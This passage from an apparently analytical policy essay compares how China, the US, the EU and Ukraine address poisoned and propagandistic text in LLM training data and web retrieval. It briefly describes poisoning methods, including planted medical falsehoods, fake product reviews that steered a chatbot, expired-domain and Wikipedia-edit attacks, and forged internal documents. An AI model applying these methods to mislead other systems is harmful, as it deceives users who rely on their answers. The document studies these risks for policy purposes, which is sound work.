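Chatbot developers face a related choice between Chinese and foreign text. Text from Chinese platforms leaves out opinions that people can't safely publish, while foreign text includes them but also contains more of what the standard forbids. Chinese text is also scarcer. In *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a report for the state-run *China Daily*, cybersecurity professor Zhang Xi says that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the data used for large models worldwide. He argues that the shortage pushes Chinese developers to use lower-quality machine-translated and synthetic text. Sinolytics' figure of 5.2% is higher, but it covers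 a single archive, Common Crawl, rather than models' training data.

### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

China's Ministry of State Security, its intelligence and secret police agency, first warned about polluted training data on August 5, 2025. According to Zou, the ministry said AI data was contaminated by false information, made-up stories and biased opinions, and proposed stricter supervision of sources. It also warned of "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next.

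The ministry supported its warning with the claim that 0.01% of false text in the training data can raise harmful output by 11.2%. It attributed this to research that the report doesn't name. The source is probably the experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in training data. The size of the effect is consistent with TechSpot's report that at a tenth of that dose, 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained false information. The experiment tested medical answers, so its results don't measure how strongly political propaganda affects a model.

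The poisoned models in the experiment also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the planted text hadn't targeted, according to TechSpot. NYU Langone reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning, so a government that relied on such tests to approve models could approve a poisoned one.

If 0.01% false text is dangerous, China's own standard is very loose. Its automated check allows up to 2% of the data to be unacceptable, 200 times as much. The two percentages measure different things, since the 2% could be pornography or copyright violations rather than false claims. But a corpus with 0.01% well-written false text would easily pass.

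The ministry's next warnings were more political. China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, reports that in late December 2025 the ministry warned about models with a systematic bias towards Western perspectives. On April 21, 2026, the ministry published a longer warning about "AI poisoning", according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The Chinese text, carried by the state broadcaster CCTV, says that sellers of chatbot manipulation post large amounts of false material online, which AI systems pick up both in training and when they search the web. It distinguishes this from tampering with a model's weights to insert a backdoor.

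In its April warning, the ministry said hostile foreign forces "may" use the same trade to spread political rumours, attack the Party and government, and carry out "ideological infiltration". Parts of the trade cross borders, but the ministry named no foreign campaign that had used it this way. It told AI companies to check where their text comes from and keep records that allow them to trace it, and asked the public to report suspicious answers.

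The best public demonstration was domestic and commercial. For a consumer rights programme in March 2026, an industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending it. China Media Project cites a Chinese business newspaper's finding that the most vulnerable models relied heavily on Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Bilibili. A rule about the share of foreign data would not have stopped this. Neither would the training-data standard's definition of training data, which covers only text used directly to train a model and excludes pages that a chatbot finds by searching. The standard's tests of a model's answers might catch some of the false recommendations.

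Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks of AI, the first being the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen was worried mainly about hostile groups using AI to write rumours cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes the ministry's related fear that networks of convincing artificial commentators could threaten the Party's leadership. Those networks would target people, but their posts could later enter training data.

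### The United States

The US government has mostly offered advice. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to record where their data comes from and to detect changes with checksums and digital signatures. It also covers two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, buying expired domains and editing Wikipedia just before someone saves a copy.

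This advice helps protect a model's weights from tampering but does little about propaganda that its publisher never altered. It is also voluntary.

American officials also test Chinese models for state narratives. In a September 2025 evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that several DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The result agrees with Waight and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's. Such tests can help an agency decide which model to use, but they examine only answers, so they can't show whether a slant came from state media in the pretraining data, the filters Chinese law requires or post-training. They also don't change the model's weights or the pages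 it retrieves.

On April 30, 2026, Diane Staheli, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the US military, warned a congressional advisory commission about a "data monoculture", in which many American developers start from the same few web archives (Staheli, 2026, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Censorship, fake accounts or planted text that affected those archives could therefore affect many supposedly independent models at once.

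Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in four pretraining corpora, which is some evidence for this. But developers filter the shared archives differently, so a planted page that reaches one model may not reach another. Staheli also lists censorship as a threat to American models.

She proposes that developers publish at least a rough account of where their data came from and how they collected and filtered it, though they could keep the full datasets secret. She thinks even this would make poisoning easier to trace and help companies coordinate a response. Since January 2026, a California law has similarly required developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. Such disclosure doesn't remove anything from a model's weights.

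A general ban on foreign propaganda in training data would probably raise First Amendment problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on people's right to receive information, and it's unclear how that reasoning would apply to a company training a model. The Constitution doesn't stop companies from filtering out propaganda voluntarily.

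### The European Union

None of the EU's three relevant sets of rules deals directly with propaganda in training data. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will have to take measures against attempts to manipulate training data. General chatbots usually aren't high-risk. The rule also concerns attacks, so it wouldn't cover ordinary state news.

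The AI Act's transparency rule applies more directly to the models behind chatbots. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains, by amount of content, from which their own crawlers collected text. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

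Such a list could expose a network like Pravda. The average site in Common Crawl's August 2026 release has about 53 pages, so a site with tens of thousands of pages would almost certainly fall in the top tenth of a similar crawl. However, a developer that got the same pages from Common Crawl instead of its own crawler may have to name only Common Crawl. Even if the summary listed a site, it would not show whether the site's text had changed the model.

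The EU's sanctions on RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets are more forceful. Since March 2022, companies in the EU may not broadcast these outlets' content or help to distribute it. The ban could plausibly cover a chatbot that searches the web and repeats an RT article to a user in Paris. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still pass on material from sanctioned outlets. It's much less clear that training a model on an article counts as distributing it, because the model usually doesn't reproduce the article. Tilde excluded sanctioned sites from its training data, but other developers may not think the law requires this.

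Sanctions against individuals do not change a model's weights or what it retrieves. When the EU sanctioned Yevgeny Shevchenko, who runs the firm behind the Pravda network, it froze any assets he had in the EU and barred him from entering, but his websites' pages stayed in the web archives.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation treats LLM grooming as part of Russia's information war and cites NewsGuard's first audit as evidence, according to the Ukrainian news site PSM.

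The ministry's remedy is a national language model called Siaivo ("radiance"), trained on verified Ukrainian data. This could reduce Ukrainians' dependence on foreign training corpora, whose material about Ukraine may be slanted. It won't protect Ukrainians who use other models such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Verified training data also won't prevent Siaivo from retrieving a Pravda page if it searches the web.

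Siaivo may also be shaped by text that nobody in Ukraine has verified. In December 2025 the mobile operator Kyivstar, which is developing the model with the ministry, announced that it would build on Google's Gemma. Google had already trained Gemma on a vast corpus, and further training on Ukrainian text doesn't remove what the model learned from that corpus. Such training doesn't guarantee better answers about the war either. When Kamińska and Klynina tested the models in Russian, Lapa, another Ukrainian model built on Gemma, gave more weight to the Kremlin's position than Gemma did.

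The ministry also warned about AI assistants that answer questions from a company's internal documents. One forged file among those documents can change the assistant's later answers. Rules about web archives or news outlets would not prevent this, so the company has to control who can add documents.

The table compares the measures by the route they reach.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Route it reaches |
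|---|---|---|
| China's training-data standard | Public AI services that register with the state, though formally recommended | Weights |
| China's state security warnings | Nobody directly | Advice on weights and retrieval |
| US joint guidance | Nobody | Weights |
| US tests of Chinese models | Nobody | Neither |
| EU rule on poisoning | Developers of high-risk systems | Weights |
| EU training summaries | Developers of general-purpose models | Neither, but discloses some sources behind the weights |
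| EU sanctions on outlets | Companies operating in the EU | Probably retrieval, doubtfully weights |
| Ukraine's national model | Its own developers | Weights of that model |

### Can the same vetting rule serve security and censorship?

Critics of China's approach don't deny that planted text can mislead chatbots. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, argues that official campaigns often combine a real harm with a political aim, and that the harm makes restrictions easier to justify. He places "AI poisoning" in a long line of official warnings about contamination, including a campaign against "toxic idol worship" that accompanied a crackdown on young people's fan culture. Human Rights in China's newsletter (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by two other organisations, which found that China's technical standards for AI increasingly contain political requirements.

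To keep planted text out of training data, a developer needs a list of unwanted content, software that recognises it and a rule about who may add to the list. Software that removes terrorist manuals can just as easily remove articles about labour protests if given the keywords. Chinese developers already have to maintain a list of 10,000 keywords and update it every week, so adding a new political restriction takes almost no extra work.

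Removing text from training data also changes what a model learns about the subjects that remain. Suppose that 100 pages describe a government's response to a flood, and 60 of them are critical. If a filter removes 50 of the critical pages, the share of uncritical pages rises from 40% to 80%. This could affect a model's answers in much the same way as a foreign state adding 200 favourable pages to the original 100, which would also make 80% of the pages uncritical (240 of 300).

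In Zou's report, professor Zhang Xi warns of adversaries who plant text that conflicts with China's core socialist values, citing foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. But a model could have learned such content from ordinary books and news by people who sincerely think Tibet should be independent. Calling it poisoning stretches the term, because it treats an opinion the government rejects as evidence of an attack.

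Defenders of these rules can reply that every developer has to choose training data and no corpus is neutral. English dominates Common Crawl, so the ministry's complaint about a Western bias has some basis. Fake medical advice harms people under any government. Democracies also restrict sources. The EU, for example, bans Russian outlets, and Tilde removed some Russian documents by topic to keep out propaganda. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", so American officials also judge models by their politics.

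Vetting isn't always censorship, but the objection to China's list still stands. The EU's ban names particular outlets controlled by a government that had invaded its neighbour, and doesn't forbid Europeans from criticising their own governments. The European Federation of Journalists objected to the ban, but RT's French branch was able to challenge it in the EU's General Court, which upheld it in July 2022. Tilde chose its own filter and described it publicly. The American order applies to what the government buys, not to what companies may offer everyone else. China's list, by contrast, can protect the government from accurate criticism by its own citizens, and developers who want to offer a public chatbot there have little practical choice but to follow it.

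Rules that only require developers to record sources are harder to abuse. If a developer keeps the web address of every page, it can remove a fake news network after someone exposes it, without an official first drawing up a list of forbidden opinions. Staheli's proposal and the part of the Chinese draft that deals with websites would both help developers do this. The risk of abuse returns when the source is a person, as in the draft's requirement to attach an identifier to text from users. A developer could still remove the network if it kept the addresses of web pages but discarded the identities of people who typed into its chatbot.
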